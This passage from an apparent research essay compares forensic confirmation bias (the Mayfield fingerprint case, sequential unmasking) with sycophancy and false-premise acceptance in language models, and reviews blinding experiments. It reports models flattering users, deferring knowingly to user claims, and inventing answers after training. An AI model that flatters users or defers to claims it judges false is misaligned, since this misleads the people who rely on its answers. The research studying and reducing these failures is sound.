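No user in Hong and Quan's experiment stated an opinion or applied pressure. Hong and Quan acknowledge this, and say that by "visual sycophancy" they don't mean that the model seeks approval. But "sycophancy" still suggests a motive, and experiments with text suggest that the motive is often unnecessary to explain a model's false answers.

Shapira and colleagues gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions along with a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed such claims even when they came from someone other than the user, and they followed an apparently credible source much more often than they followed the user. Telling the models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, made little difference. However, an unsupported claim had more influence when it came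 from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

The results from Islam and colleagues fit this account. In the single-message version of their test, stating the wrong answer flatly changed 58% of answers on average, while presenting it as the user's belief changed about 30%. A model mainly trying to please the user should presumably respond at least as strongly to the belief. But "I believe" also signals doubt, which would weaken the claim as evidence.

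A leading question needs no stated opinion at all. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, found that rewording factual questions to favour one side substantially changed the accuracy of language models. One of their examples asks which health risks of MSG, a flavour enhancer, science has proven. They describe the model's output as a mixture over hidden factors θ, such as different interpretations of the task:

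P(z | x) = ∫ P(z | x, θ) P(θ | x) dθ

Here x is the prompt, z is the answer, and θ is an interpretation of the prompt. Leading wording changes P(θ | x), the weight on each interpretation, so "list the risks" may get more weight than "check whether there are any risks". The formula describes this effect without assuming that the model is trying to please anyone, but it doesn't identify a mechanism inside the model.

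A false answer to "Where is it altered?" is therefore better described, by default, as accepting a false premise than as sycophancy. The stronger term, "sycophancy", fits when the model's answer changes with what the user believes or wants. Researchers can test for this by attributing the same claim to someone else.

### Which remedy fits which cause

If weak perception is the cause, the remedy is better vision, help from forensic software, or a rule that the model should decline to answer when the image is inconclusive. If the cause is attention, the remedy is to redirect it to the relevant part of the image. Fan and colleagues tried this by adding a few trained inputs to the prompt, but the improvements on standard tests were mostly small.

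The remedy for answer completion is a neutral question, or a check of the premise before the model builds on it. Lyu and colleagues tried adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence. The added check raised the share of correct answers on everyday scenes by 2 to 15 points in all ten models. It also made some models doubt true statements. When the check followed a true sentence, Qwen3.6-35B kept only 80% of its correct answers about charts.

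Training on examples of successful correction worked better, raising the share of correct answers after a false sentence from 61% to 88% in InternVL3.5-8B and from 70% to 85% in MiMo-VL-7B. Accuracy after a true sentence stayed above 93%. If one-sided training examples cause the error, the obvious remedy is to add authentic images where the right response is to report nothing.

If the model has its own answer but knowingly defers to the user, it makes sense to use methods that bring out that answer, such as putting the question to a copy of the model that hasn't been given the user's claim. But Eldagla and colleagues argue that the model has no settled answer. If they are right, telling it to report what it really sees would achieve little.

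Training a model to correct a misdiagnosed fault can make it invent more answers. Hong and Quan tried to reduce visual sycophancy in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the better one. After training, the model invented answers for 99.7% of black images, up from 45.8%. Hong and Quan had chosen the training cases with their original, faulty rule and marked the model's responses to black images as the worse answers. Among the test questions, almost two thirds of the responses that this rule labelled sycophantic were actually refusals, so the training may have taught the model not to refuse.

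If the cause is a reward for agreement, developers could reward justified disagreement instead, but a model that resists false claims may also resist true ones. Shapira and colleagues tested this with a mixture of correct and incorrect suggestions. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted only 27%, while Sonnet 5 adopted 98%.

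## How does forensic science limit the effect of examiners' expectations?

Human examiners can also find what they expect to find. Forensic scientists have studied this problem since at least the 1980s and have designed procedures that control what an examiner knows and when.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, the FBI searched a computer database for the source of a latent print, the often blurred or partial mark that a finger leaves on a surface. The search returned Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer from Oregon, as a possible match. FBI examiners concluded with "100%" certainty that the print was his, other experts confirmed their conclusion, and the authorities arrested Mayfield, who was innocent.

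*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes four ways in which expectations could have entered the Mayfield fingerprint examination. The database ranked its candidates by similarity, which suggested an answer. The examiners studied Mayfield's prints alongside the latent print instead of analysing the latent print first. They knew he was on an FBI watch list. The experts who verified the match knew what the first examiner had decided.

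The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case and concluded that confirmation bias had played a role. The side-by-side comparison had probably encouraged circular reasoning. An examiner who sees a clear detail in the suspect's print may make out the same detail in a smudge, then count it as evidence that the prints match.

Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) introduced the term "forensic confirmation bias" for this kind of error, in which an examiner's beliefs, motives or circumstances affect how they collect, perceive or interpret evidence. An honest examiner can make this error without noticing it. But we can't tell from the Mayfield case alone how much the examiners' expectations mattered, because the two prints did look alike.

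### Experts who contradicted themselves

*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (Dror, Charlton and Péron, 2006) describes an experiment that used the Mayfield case as misleading context. Five fingerprint experts, with an average of 17 years' experience, agreed to be tested at an unannounced time during the following year. For each expert, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints from a real case that the expert had declared a match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

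A colleague then gave each participant their old pair and said these were the prints the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Participants were told to ignore this background and judge only the prints. One expert declared a match again, three now declared a definite non-match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

No control group re-examined old prints without the Madrid story, so the experts may have changed their conclusions through ordinary inconsistency. Kassin and colleagues cite a study in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached different conclusions about 10% of the time. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five experts would change their conclusions is below one in a thousand, so inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain the result.

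The size of the effect is much less certain. With only five experts, a 95% confidence interval for the share who would change their conclusion runs from about 28% to more than 99%. The story was also unusually strong, since it effectively gave the experts the answer. It pushed them towards a false exclusion, whereas the Mayfield error was a false match.

### Mixed results since then

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, studied how context affects a second examiner who checks the first one's work. It influenced both fingerprint specialists and laypeople, but laypeople more. The specialists tended to avoid reaching a conclusion, which can lose real evidence but doesn't accuse anyone.

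In 2021, Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror published a study of 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries. According to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*, contextual information biased what the examiners observed, and consistency between examiners was low. *Contextual bias by Forensic Document Examination trainees* (2024) describes an experiment in which 24 students in China compared ambiguous signatures. Different background information led to clearly different conclusions and biased how the students' written reports assessed the features of the handwriting.

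The closest human parallel to a leading prompt is a murder case described in *GenAI Mirage* (Casu, Guarnera and colleagues, 2023). A technical consultant had to determine whether a car in surveillance footage had a passenger. The consultant identified a bright spot as a face with certainty, although the spot disappeared as the car moved and then came back dark. Casu and colleagues attribute the spot to a reflection and video compression.

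Fifteen students without any background then viewed frames from the footage and were asked, "What do you observe in this image?" They reported a face with certainty in only two of 165 responses. This suggests that the consultant's task influenced what the consultant saw, but doesn't prove it. The students weren't asked to look for a passenger, but they also had different training from the consultant, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of the request.

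Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, assigned misleading information at random. They asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a criminal with three presumably innocent candidates from a supposed computer search. In one task, each candidate had a made-up confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the criminal (4.21 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others), but they chose each one as the culprit about equally often.

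In the other task, each candidate had a made-up biography. Of the people who chose a culprit, 51% picked the candidate with similar past convictions, about twice the share for either of the others. The biographies' overall effect on the similarity ratings fell just short of statistical significance. So information can change either what people report seeing or what they decide, with little or no effect on the other. However, most participants did badly on an attention check, which may have weakened both effects.

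Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) found that withholding case information made no difference, and neither did removing only its irrelevant parts. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, they gave expert fingerprint examiners and students varying amounts of this information before asking them to compare fingerprints and shoe prints.

The difficulty of the evidence may explain some of this disagreement. In earlier laboratory work by Dror and others, emotional context made students more likely to declare a match when the fingerprints were unclear, but it had little effect on clear matches and non-matches. Stewart and Kukucka cite similar results for difficult fingerprints, distorted bite marks and inconclusive polygraph charts. The evidence therefore supports a real effect that is most likely when the material is ambiguous.

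### What an examiner needs to know

To control this effect, a laboratory must first decide which information an examiner needs. Task-irrelevant information is case information that doesn't help with the analysis and could sway it. Cuellar, Mauro and Luby (2021), in *A probabilistic formalization of contextual bias in forensic analysis*, give a mathematical definition. Let x be the suspect's print, y the latent print and I the extra information. Then I is task-irrelevant if

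P(x, y | same source, I) = P(x, y | same source),

and if the same equation holds for "different sources". In words, if we already knew whether one person had left both prints, learning I would not change how likely the prints were to look as they do.

The curved surface that the latent print came from is relevant because a curve can make a print wider, so the examiner should expect some difference in shape even if both prints came from the same finger. A suspect's criminal record is irrelevant. It may make the suspect more likely to have left the print, but it doesn't affect what that print would look like. The same is true of a confession, even though it can be strong evidence of guilt.

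Some researchers object that context can make examiners more accurate. Stewart and Kukucka reply that accuracy and bias are separate issues. If an examiner declares a match because the suspect confessed, a jury may count the confession twice, once on its own and once through the match, even if the match is correct. The record of editing software could be counted twice in the same way.

High accuracy can also hide a bias towards declaring a match, much as it hid the AIDE detector's tendency to call authentic images forged. The double-counting argument answers the objection when the information is irrelevant, but it doesn't show that examiners make fewer errors without it.

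### Sequential unmasking for DNA

A suspect's DNA profile is harder to manage than a confession, because the analyst has to see it eventually. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed revealing such material in stages:

1. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample alone. This means listing its alleles (the genetic variants found in it), estimating how many people contributed, and judging how likely it is that the test missed some alleles. The analyst then records which alleles would include or exclude a person.
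2. If the sample should contain a known person's DNA, such as the victim's in a sexual assault case, the analyst sees that person's profile next. The analyst works out what the unknown contributor's profile looks like and updates the written criteria.
3. The laboratory calculates how common people who meet these criteria are in the population.
4. Only then does the analyst compare the suspects' profiles with the criteria.

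The analyst calculates how rare a fit would be before seeing the suspects' profiles, so that the profiles can't influence what counts as a fit. Suppose that a degraded sample gives results at five places in the genome, and that one person in ten would fit the result at each place. If the results are independent, one person in 100,000 would fit at all five. But if the analyst sees the suspect's profile first, finds that it fits at four places and dismisses the mismatch at the fifth as a missed allele, the standard becomes a fit at four or more places, which about one person in 2,200 would meet. Reporting the original figure would then overstate the rarity of such a fit by a factor of 46.

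Krane and colleagues also recommended dividing the work between a case manager, who knows the details of the case and decides what to test and how, and an analyst, who receives only what the current step requires. The case manager can still use the context, for example to choose an extraction method that suits the material on which the sample was found. Krane and colleagues acknowledged that case managers could accidentally leak information to analysts, and suggested that laboratories might eventually need formal barriers.

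### Should laboratories wait for better evidence?

Two published responses questioned the evidence for the proposal. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, agreed that a suspect's profile should not influence the analysis, but said nobody knew how often it did in DNA work. Without that figure, laboratories couldn't tell whether the new procedure had helped. Brent Ostrum, a Canadian document examiner, reviewed the studies that Krane and colleagues had cited in support. Several had tested only students, and one study of 180 mental health experts had found no significant bias. Ostrum thought that introducing a remedy before understanding the problem might cause worse problems.

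Ostrum also pointed out that misleading context mostly pushed experts away from a match. In a second experiment from 2006, by Dror and Charlton, six experts re-examined 48 pairs of prints they had judged before. They changed 5 of 24 earlier matches but only 1 of 24 earlier exclusions. Stewart and Kukucka report that experts in this study changed 17% of their judgments after hints that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Both sets of figures fit if half of the pairs came with a hint and the experts changed four of those 24 judgments. In that case, they also changed two of the 24 judgments made without a hint, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

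Krane and colleagues replied that false exclusions also do harm, because they can let guilty people go free. They added that investigators mostly submit evidence they think is incriminating, so bias in real casework probably favours a match more than it did in the experiment. They argued that anyone who thinks trained examiners are immune to such a common human tendency should have to prove it, and said that sequential unmasking has "virtually no cost".

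The case for acting early is reasonable if the cost is low, but the claim of "virtually no cost" is too optimistic because the procedure needs a second qualified person who knows the case, and a small laboratory may not have one to spare.

### Limits on changing the analysis

Under the 2008 proposal, examiners could freely change their initial analysis after seeing the suspect's profile, provided they documented the changes. Documentation would make a biased revision visible but would not prevent it. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror et al., 2015) therefore proposed linear sequential unmasking (LSU). LSU still requires examiners to analyse the crime scene evidence first, but it also has them record their confidence in each judgment and limits later changes.

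The limits on revising the initial analysis are flexible because a reference sample can alert an examiner to a mistake. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add observations but not delete any. It might also base the limits on confidence ratings, so that examiners could revise low-confidence judgments fairly freely, but changes to high-confidence ones would require a blind review by another examiner or be forbidden. If the initial analysis contains many low-confidence judgments, several examiners could analyse the evidence independently and then agree on an interpretation before anyone sees the reference sample.

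The evidence that the order matters is mixed. Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, in *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, asked examiners whether latent prints were good enough to compare. Examiners were more inclined to say yes when they saw the latent print beside a non-matching print than when they saw it alone, even if the latent print was highly unsuitable. But in Schiffer and Champod's *The potential (negative) influence of observational biases at the analysis stage* (2007), neither a comparison print nor case information affected how 48 forensic science students analysed latent prints. The results may differ because of the participants' expertise, the choice of prints or the judgment requested.

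### Ranking information

LSU suits work in which an examiner compares two items, such as fingerprints or bullets. In 2021, Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended it to other work, such as autopsies and digital forensics, under the name LSU-Expanded (LSU-E). It ranks each piece of information by three criteria:

- **Biasing power:** how strongly it pushes an examiner towards a conclusion.
- **Objectivity:** how little its meaning depends on who interprets it.
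- **Relevance:** how essential it is to the analysis.

Examiners start with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. They should not receive irrelevant information at all.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned these criteria into a worksheet for casework. A case manager or examiner rates each item from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance, explains the ratings, and notes how the laboratory will handle it. High ratings are a reason to delay or exclude the item. The table shows some of the suggested ratings and what they imply for a fingerprint case.

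| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent print | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse first |
| Suspect's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show after the latent print analysis |
| Database ranking | 4 | 4 | 3 | Show after a first decision |
| Another examiner's decision | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold from the verifier |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |

The suspect's print and the other examiner's decision have the same biasing power, but the examiner needs the print to do the comparison. The examiner therefore sees the print later and is never shown the decision. The ratings draw on published experiments but are still judgments, and two case managers might well rate the same item differently.

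Critics worry that laboratories will withhold essential information from examiners. The pathologist who performed the autopsy on George Floyd chose not to watch the video of the events before his death until after the autopsy, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are the starting point of the investigation and that nobody should hide them at any stage. They would conceal details such as race instead. They suggest finding out which details cause bias by imagining the same events with different people. For example, they ask whether fentanyl would appear among the causes of death if a large Black man had knelt on the neck of a small, handcuffed white woman who had the drug in her blood.

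Under LSU-E, the restraint can still be relevant, so the dispute is mainly about when the pathologist should learn of it. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, an LSU-E autopsy starts with the body. This keeps the video from influencing the first description of the injuries, and has little downside if the pathologist can return to the body after watching it. But the circumstances of the death may show which tissues to examine, and an autopsy is hard to repeat. A case manager who has watched the video could reduce the risk of missing those tissues by requesting the necessary tests without explaining why.

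### The Mayfield print under LSU

The example below applies these procedures together to the Mayfield case. Its steps follow the order given by LSU and the worksheet's suggestions for the case, but the numbers of details are invented.

1. A case manager removes the watch-list entry and everything else about Mayfield's life from the file. The examiner receives only the latent print and facts about the surface it came from.
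2. The examiner marks ten details in the latent print, such as places where a ridge ends or splits, and rates six as certain and four as doubtful. This record goes on file.
3. A colleague runs the database search, removes the similarity scores and shuffles the candidates.
4. The examiner compares each candidate with the recorded details. Mayfield's print agrees with seven of them and conflicts with one certain and two doubtful details.
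5. The examiner may reinterpret the doubtful details, giving reasons. Changing the certain one requires a review by another examiner who doesn't know what the comparison showed. If that review confirms the original reading, the conflict stays on record and counts against a match.
6. After the examiner reaches a decision, the colleague reveals the ranking and scores. The examiner must document and justify any change of mind.
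7. A second examiner repeats the comparison without knowing the first examiner's conclusion.

This procedure would have made circular reasoning harder but might not have prevented the error. If Mayfield's print had agreed with all six certain details, the examiner could still have reinterpreted the doubtful ones and declared a match. A large database will sometimes contain someone else's print that is extremely similar to the latent print.

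According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI Laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach partly because of the inspector general's findings about circular reasoning.

### Line-ups and blind verification

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) does not remove the expectations that examiners form from past results. Krane and colleagues cite a study of four crime laboratories in which, on average, more than 90% of results linked a suspect to the crime scene or the victim. An examiner with that experience may expect a match even without seeing the case file.

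An evidence line-up weakens the examiner's expectation of a match by placing the suspect's sample among similar ones from people who could not have been the source. If a line-up has one suspect and five of these fillers, an examiner who picks at random will choose a filler five times out of six, and the laboratory will know the choice is wrong. Line-ups can therefore also help to measure error rates. In an ordinary comparison with a single suspect, a false match usually looks the same as a true one.

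Database searches don't include candidates known to be innocent, so every candidate is a possible suspect. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding similar-looking people who had died before the crime. They also describe an experiment in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before examiners saw them. Examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top of the list and declared it a match more often, whether or not it was one.

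In blind verification, the second examiner doesn't know what the first one concluded. Suppose an examiner working alone wrongly declares a match in one of every 50 comparisons of prints from different people. If two examiners' errors were independent, both would make this mistake in one comparison out of 2,500. If the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion and simply adopted it half the time, both would be wrong in about one out of 100. The benefit of blinding is probably smaller than this suggests, because a deceptive pair of prints can mislead both examiners even when neither knows the other's conclusion.

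### Do the procedures reduce error?

There is much less evidence on how to reduce bias than on bias itself. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) cites a systematic review of forensic mental health research in which most studies examined bias but few described effective ways to reduce it. The paper still recommends external procedures such as LSU-E, on the grounds that self-awareness and willpower are not enough. The 2006 experiment is consistent with that, since the experts were told to ignore the Madrid story.

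The most favourable results come from small or inexperienced groups. In a 1984 experiment by Larry Miller, 12 trained document examiners, four of them already qualified to testify in court, compared signatures on three forged cheques with known handwriting. Six received potentially biasing information and handwriting from one suspect. Four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques, and a fifth was undecided. The other six received handwriting from three suspects and no biasing information, and all correctly ruled out every suspect.

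Miller changed two things at once, so either the blinding or the additional suspects could explain the result. The groups were also tiny, and chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as four false identifications versus none about 6% of the time.

In *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias*, Quigley-McBride (2020) had novices compare fingerprints using line-ups, which neutralised the effect of contextual information. A second experiment suggested that laboratories could save work by using line-ups only for verification and still reduce incorrect matches. But Quigley-McBride and colleagues note in their guide to the worksheet that line-ups also make people more cautious. Some of the reduction in false matches may therefore come from people being less willing to declare any match, which would also mean missing some true ones.

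Pena and colleagues tested blinding and redaction with fingerprint experts and found no benefit. However, the case information had no measurable effect on the participants, so the procedures had no measurable bias to remove. The result is a reason to doubt that blinding always helps, but it can't show whether blinding works when context does mislead examiners.

Delaying irrelevant information did not reduce its biasing effect in an experiment that Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) ran and discuss in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*. In the experiment, 308 laypeople judged how likely a fictitious offender was to commit another crime, using a standard tool that converts facts about an offender into a risk score. One group received only the relevant facts, while the other two also received irrelevant information, either before or after using the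 tool. The irrelevant information biased the final judgments equally in both cases.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant information, not delayed it. They also criticised the researchers for telling participants the correct risk score after they used the tool, which doesn't happen in real assessments. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that psychologists often have little guidance on what is relevant, so in practice they use irrelevant information. They said the feedback gave everyone the same starting point.

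In the experiment, the group that never received the irrelevant information made less biased judgments, which supports withholding it. But the experiment also shows that a sound first analysis doesn't protect the same person's final judgment from bias after they learn more. If the person who does the analysis must also see the rest of the file, the court needs the record of the first analysis as well as the final opinion.

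## Does blinding work on language models?

A developer can blind a language model to a confession by leaving it out of the prompt. It is less clear whether describing the evidence first helps a model handle the rest of the file better, as linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is meant to help human examiners. The closest test, *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026), uses pictures of odd scenes, not forensic material.

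### A witness and an arbiter

Lai and Huang used 499 computer-generated pictures that defy common sense, such as one of ice cream in a microwave. For each picture, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the answer shown in the picture, and a confident false sentence describing a more ordinary scene. For a picture of salt with coffee, for example, the false sentence described sugar.

The full procedure uses two separate calls to the same model:

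1. The "witness" call contains the picture and the question but not the false sentence. Its instructions are to report only what is visible and to give a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The "arbiter" call contains the question, the false sentence and the witness's report, but not the picture. If the report contradicts the sentence, the arbiter should trust the report when its confidence is above 0.7. It should fall back on the sentence only when confidence is below 0.4 or the witness could not see the relevant detail.

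The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the text was false.

| Model | Everything in one call | Witness report alone | Two calls, witness also given the text | Two calls, text withheld from witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
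| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1 improved the most, from 7.9% with everything in one call to 84.2% with full separation, even though the one-call prompt already included an instruction to prioritise the picture. Letting the witness see the false sentence lowered GPT-5.1's score by about 20 points and the scores of four of the other models by between 3 and 8 points.

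The jump from 7.9% to 84.2% probably overstates the benefit of blinding, because many of the questions are about what is usual. For example, the answer marked correct for "What food is usually heated in a microwave?" is ice cream, though "leftovers" would be a sensible reply. The arbiter is told to answer about the particular picture rather than what is typical, but the one-call prompt doesn't include this instruction. In one call, GPT-5.1 also scored only 17.8% with a correct description of the picture and 26.3% with no text, so false text can't be the main reason for its low scores.

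The two versions of the two-call procedure (63.7% and 84.2%) make a fairer comparison, since the arbiter had the same instructions in both. But the witness prompts differed in more than the false sentence. The prompt with the text encouraged the witness to use it to identify objects, while the blinded prompt asked for an objective description.

The arbiter's rule about which source to trust also seems to matter a great deal. In one control, GPT-5.1 described the picture in one call and answered in another, where it was told to use its best judgment if the sources conflicted. It scored 11.8%. In a second control, it was told to list the visual evidence and the text's claims separately before answering, all in a single call, and it scored 73.5%. Most of the improvement was therefore possible without withholding any information from the model.

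### When withholding text lowers accuracy

Kimi-K2.5 scored 58.8% when the witness lacked the text, compared with 64.0% when the witness had it. Qwen3-Instruct did best with everything in one call, scoring 77.8%, about ten points more than with full separation.

The results also depended on the source of the false text. When GPT-4o rewrote it for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68% in one call and 85% with full separation. The other three models tested on these pictures did better in one call than with full separation, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4 points and Qwen3-Instruct and Kimi-K2.5 by 16 points each. Lai and Huang suggest that even false text can help some models interpret a strange picture, perhaps because it mentions the right general subject.

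Full separation can also lose real evidence, because the arbiter has only the witness's report. Qwen3-Instruct correctly identified a Phillips screwdriver when it was given everything in one call, but answered "no tool visible" under full separation. A forensic system could also show the arbiter the photograph, but then the case text could influence how the model interprets the image.

McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026), in *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, tested how much diagnostic information survives in a description. Four small models described medical images, and GPT-5.1 then made a diagnosis from the description alone. This raised Gemma's F1 score for skin cancer to 65%, 23 points higher than when Gemma was asked directly. But half of the images showed cancer, so answering "yes" every time would have scored about 67%. On the hardest task, recognising breast cancer in tissue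 samples, results stayed near chance. Separating description from judgment can't recover details missing from the description.

### The witness still sees the question

Lai and Huang withheld the false sentence from the witness but still gave the witness the question. If an investigator asks "Where is this photograph altered?", that question puts the false premise into the call that is supposed to be blind.

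One remedy is to rewrite the request before the model receives it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested this with text in *Ask Don't Tell*. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into assertions of varying confidence. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave much more sycophantic replies to the assertions than to the questions.

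The most effective remedy was to have a separate model turn the assertion into a question and pass on only the question. Having the same model rewrite the assertion as a question and then answer it in the same context helped less, and an instruction not to be sycophantic helped least. But the topics had no clear answers, so the study measured agreement and flattery, not accuracy. "Where is it altered?" is already a question, yet it assumes an alteration, so a rewriting program for forensic use would need instructions to remove presuppositions as well as assertions.

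*Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) takes a weaker approach than blinding. The model first filters the user's prompt, then must cite visual findings before answering. But the original prompt stays in the model's input, so the method relies on the model giving more weight to recent text.

### Asking a model to ignore information

Blinding would be unnecessary if a model could ignore information when asked. Christian and Mazor (2026) tested this in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 written descriptions of 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions stated the person's race and gender, and one left out both. The model's answer to that version shows what it decides when blinded.

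The table shows the average absolute difference in the log odds of "yes" between the blind answers and the others. A difference of 1.34 means the odds changed by a factor of about 3.8.

| Prompt with race and gender included | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version, added to the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

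All three interventions moved the answers further from the blind answers, although they partly reduced the average preference for particular groups. Some of the shift may come from the added instructions themselves, which the blind prompts did not contain.

Christian and Mazor then asked a fresh copy of the model about the redacted version and gave its answer to the original model. This brought the original model's answers closer to the blind ones than they were with any instruction or with none.

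They also tested Qwen and GPT-4.1 on 60 disputes, such as roommates arguing about dirty dishes. Each prompt contained both people's accounts in full and labelled one as the user's. Both models tended to favour the user. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user on average. When each model instead received the verdict of a copy of itself whose prompt identified the parties only by letters, Qwen followed that verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%.

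GPT-4.1 followed the blinded copy's verdict more often when it favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Qwen's figures were 94% and 89%, which are inconsistent with its overall figure of 85%. Christian and Mazor see the difference as evidence of knowing sycophancy, but it could also mean that the label changed how the models weighed the accounts. Either way, using the blinded copy's answer directly would avoid this remaining bias.

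The researchers wrote the redacted prompts for these tests themselves because the models redacted poorly. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 consulted a copy only 24% of the time. Pronouns revealed the person's gender in a third of its requests and in 78% of Qwen's. In forensic work, a person or a well-tested program should therefore do the redaction.

Similar evidence comes from computer security. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a study of code comments that falsely described the code as safe. Withholding the comments from the model worked better than telling it to distrust them. The paper also cites a test of 100 samples in which misleading comments had no significant effect on leading models, so the need for blinding may vary.

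### Replacing names with codes

Some analyses need most of a record but not the identities in it. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) replaced names with codes such as "Gene_088" and compared the model's answers with those it gave when it had the names.

In one test, Claude ranked 20 possible drug targets from 100 genes for each of four cancers, using only numerical data about the genes. Hiding the gene names changed an average of 16% of the top 20. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, ranked first under its own name and fifth under a code. Claude justified the higher rank by citing existing drugs that target KRAS, though the data didn't include them. In another test, hiding company names changed 35% of the top 20 in a ranking of shares.

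Cuccarese doesn't claim that the blinded rankings were better. Both sets of cancer rankings included the same number of approved drug targets, and knowing that drugs can target KRAS is useful. The comparison measures how much a name affects the result, not whether the effect is a mistake. Cuccarese ran each cancer comparison only once, so ordinary variation between runs may account for part of the 16%.

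A forensic file could use a code in place of a suspect's name, but other details may still identify the suspect. In Cuccarese's data, a mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer was enough to identify the gene KRAS. A photograph might show a famous face or a news agency's watermark. Some names also carry information that the analysis needs. For example, a camera's model name may help an examiner judge whether the noise in a photograph is normal.

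### How blinding a model differs from blinding a person

People are bad at working out what they would have thought without a piece of information. A fresh call to a model has no memory of the previous one, unless the software adds saved notes or earlier messages. A laboratory can therefore ask the same model about the same photograph with and without a confession and look for bias in that case. To make this comparison with human experts, researchers in the 2006 fingerprint experiment had to use comparisons that the experts had made years earlier. Models' answers vary between identical calls, so each version of the question needs repeating. Christian and Mazor averaged 50 calls for each GPT-4.1 measurement.

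Even in a fresh call, a model keeps the expectations it learned in training. In *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), researchers covered the main lesion in 200 skin images. The model still made a diagnosis in 88% of cases, defaulting to basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Removing the case file would not remove a habit like this, nor would it remove the expectations that LEGION, the detector trained only on fakes, learned in training.

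Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open-weight models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. If ρ is this correlation, N answers are worth about as much as

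N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and averaging them reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%.

These correlations matter for blind verification. Suppose a model has the same error rate as the examiner in the earlier example, one false alarm in 50. If two calls had independent errors, both would be wrong once in 2,500. If false alarms were as correlated as the estimates were, two calls to the same model would both be wrong once in 55, and calls to two different models once in 83. The real correlation for forgeries is unknown, but a second copy's agreement is clearly weaker evidence than it appears.

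Choosing models from different developers may help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. In the 2025 study, more accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so using more accurate models might not solve the problem.

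Having a model check a blinded copy's answer may not help much either, because the model is likely to accept the kind of mistakes its copy makes. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested models on arithmetic, logic and science and found that they adopted wrong answers more readily when these resembled their own typical errors. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

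### A protocol for one photograph

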